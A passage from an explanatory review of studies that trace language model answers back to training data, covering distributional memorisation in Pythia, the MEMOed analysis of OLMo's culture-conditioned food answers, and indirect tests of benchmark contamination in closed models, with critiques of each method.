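For example, if 1,000 documents contained "capital of Belgium" and 700 of those also contained "Brussels", the estimate would be 0.7. Wang and colleagues ranked the phrase pairs by this estimate and by the model's own probability, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They call this agreement *distributional memorisation*. They mainly tested Pythia models of many sizes, trained on the Pile.

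| Task | Agreement with the counts | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, with a correlation above 0.35 | Agreement rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Weaker, above 0.25 | Agreement falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally weaker still | Agreement falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that no training document contains |
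| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

Wang and colleagues' results fit those of Ruis and colleagues, with factual answers more closely tied to the training text than mathematical ones. Wang and colleagues also used a simpler method to estimate the influence of up to 50 documents on each test item. The documents mattered most for trivia and least for translation.

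However, their measure is not a good indicator of recall. A model that predicted nationalities only from surname endings such as "-enko" could agree with the counts even for people no document mentions.

The opposite label, *distributional generalisation*, is more misleading. Wang and colleagues define it as the lack of agreement, so a model that produced random words would appear to generalise perfectly. The Pythia models got fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems right, and a model that can't solve the problems hasn't generalised in any useful sense. Translation scores improved with model size, so the new phrase pairs there are more likely to reflect skill, though some will be mistakes.

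The check for contamination was also incomplete. It showed that the Pile shared no runs of 8 or 14 words with the test items, but exact matching of this kind misses semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning in different words.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a simpler form of the same idea, predicting each word from the longest preceding run of text that occurs in the training data. Wang and colleagues had also tried this version and found that it never matched the models' probabilities better than the phrase pairs did.

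### Does the model know what Trinidadians eat?

Counts can also show when a plausible answer has little to do with the question. For *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2025) had the open model OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "For dinner, my Indian neighbor probably likes eating". They collected 300 answers about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures.

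A method called MEMOed tests whether the training text links an item to a culture. It takes all the documents that mention the item, such as dosa, and finds those in which a culture's name appears close by and often enough to be relevant. If one culture's share of the documents stands out clearly from the rest, as India's does for dosa, the item counts as memorised for that culture. Items that the model named for more than half of the cultures, such as rice, count as "diffuse associations".

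| Culture | Training documents that mention it | Memorised items | Share of answers that were memorised | Share that were diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 60.3 million | 57 | 43% | 49% |
| China | 173.2 million | 58 | 12% | 80% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2.6 million | 0 | 0% | 63% |

About 4% of the foods the model named, 98 in all, made up 79% of its answers. Cultures with more training documents tended to have more memorised items (a correlation of 0.67), but New Zealand had 31.4 million documents and no memorised items, perhaps because few foods are specific to it.

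"Rice" is probably a correct answer for Trinidad, but the model seems to have produced it without using any information about Trinidad. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would count it as knowledge of Trinidadian food.

About a fifth of the answers for Trinidad were foods that the model had memorised for other cultures. "Memorised" here means that the training text contains a strong link between the food and the culture, which the model has probably learned. Li and colleagues treat these answers as a bias towards cultures that appear often in the training text, and their examples include chow mein (China) and channa (Pakistan). But borrowing can also be a good analogy, since many Trinidadians have Indian ancestors and channa, or chickpeas, is the filling of the country's best-known street food. MEMOed can't be used to distinguish a sensible guess from a bias, because it measures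 only where the food appears in the text. It also doesn't test how the model answers when the documents that mention the food are missing.

### When the training text is secret

All of these studies needed access to training data. Anyone can search the text used to train Pythia and OLMo, and public tools can count phrases across trillions of tokens. Because the data was open, outsiders could find the copies of ZebraLogic, and the Olmo developers then fixed the error. Ruis and colleagues published many of the documents they found, but nobody outside Cohere can rerun the rankings because they used the company's private data.

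Even with full access, ranking the entire pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample.

Outsiders can't run any of these searches on the training text of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can't establish how many duplicates of a benchmark it contains or whether it includes a biography of a particular person. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3, because their training data is larger and developers now often create paraphrases on purpose. That seems likely, but only the developers can check.

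Outsiders have to rely on indirect tests, such as comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried other indirect tests on six models, including GPT-4o, using exam questions from MMLU. In the first, they searched the web for 513 questions and found 13.8% of them online with the right answer. A developer could therefore have collected those questions and answers, but the search doesn't show whether any developer did.

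They also reworded 100 questions to describe the key terms instead of naming them, and the models' average accuracy fell by 7 points. The drop could mean the models had memorised the original wording, but a question that doesn't name its key terms is also harder to understand.

Reddy M and Karmakar claim that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation. They hid a word in each question and asked the models to fill it in, which the models did correctly 47% of the time. They compare this with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which would almost never work. But predicting a missing word from its context is close to what language models are trained to do. Any competent model could complete "What is the ___ of the line passing through these two points?" without having seen the question before. A better baseline would be the same test on newly written questions.

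Hiding one of the *wrong* answers gives stronger evidence, because a model usually can't work out exactly which wrong answer an examiner chose. The models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. Some of these successes will be easy guesses, such as the missing number in a regular series, so new questions would be a useful baseline here too.

DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a technical fault. The model never reproduced a hidden word or answer exactly, and it got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual, "distributed" kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that their software misread the model's output.

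Developers could settle many of these questions without releasing their training text. They could run searches for outside researchers and publish only the counts. They could also publish the number of semantic duplicates they find for each benchmark they report.
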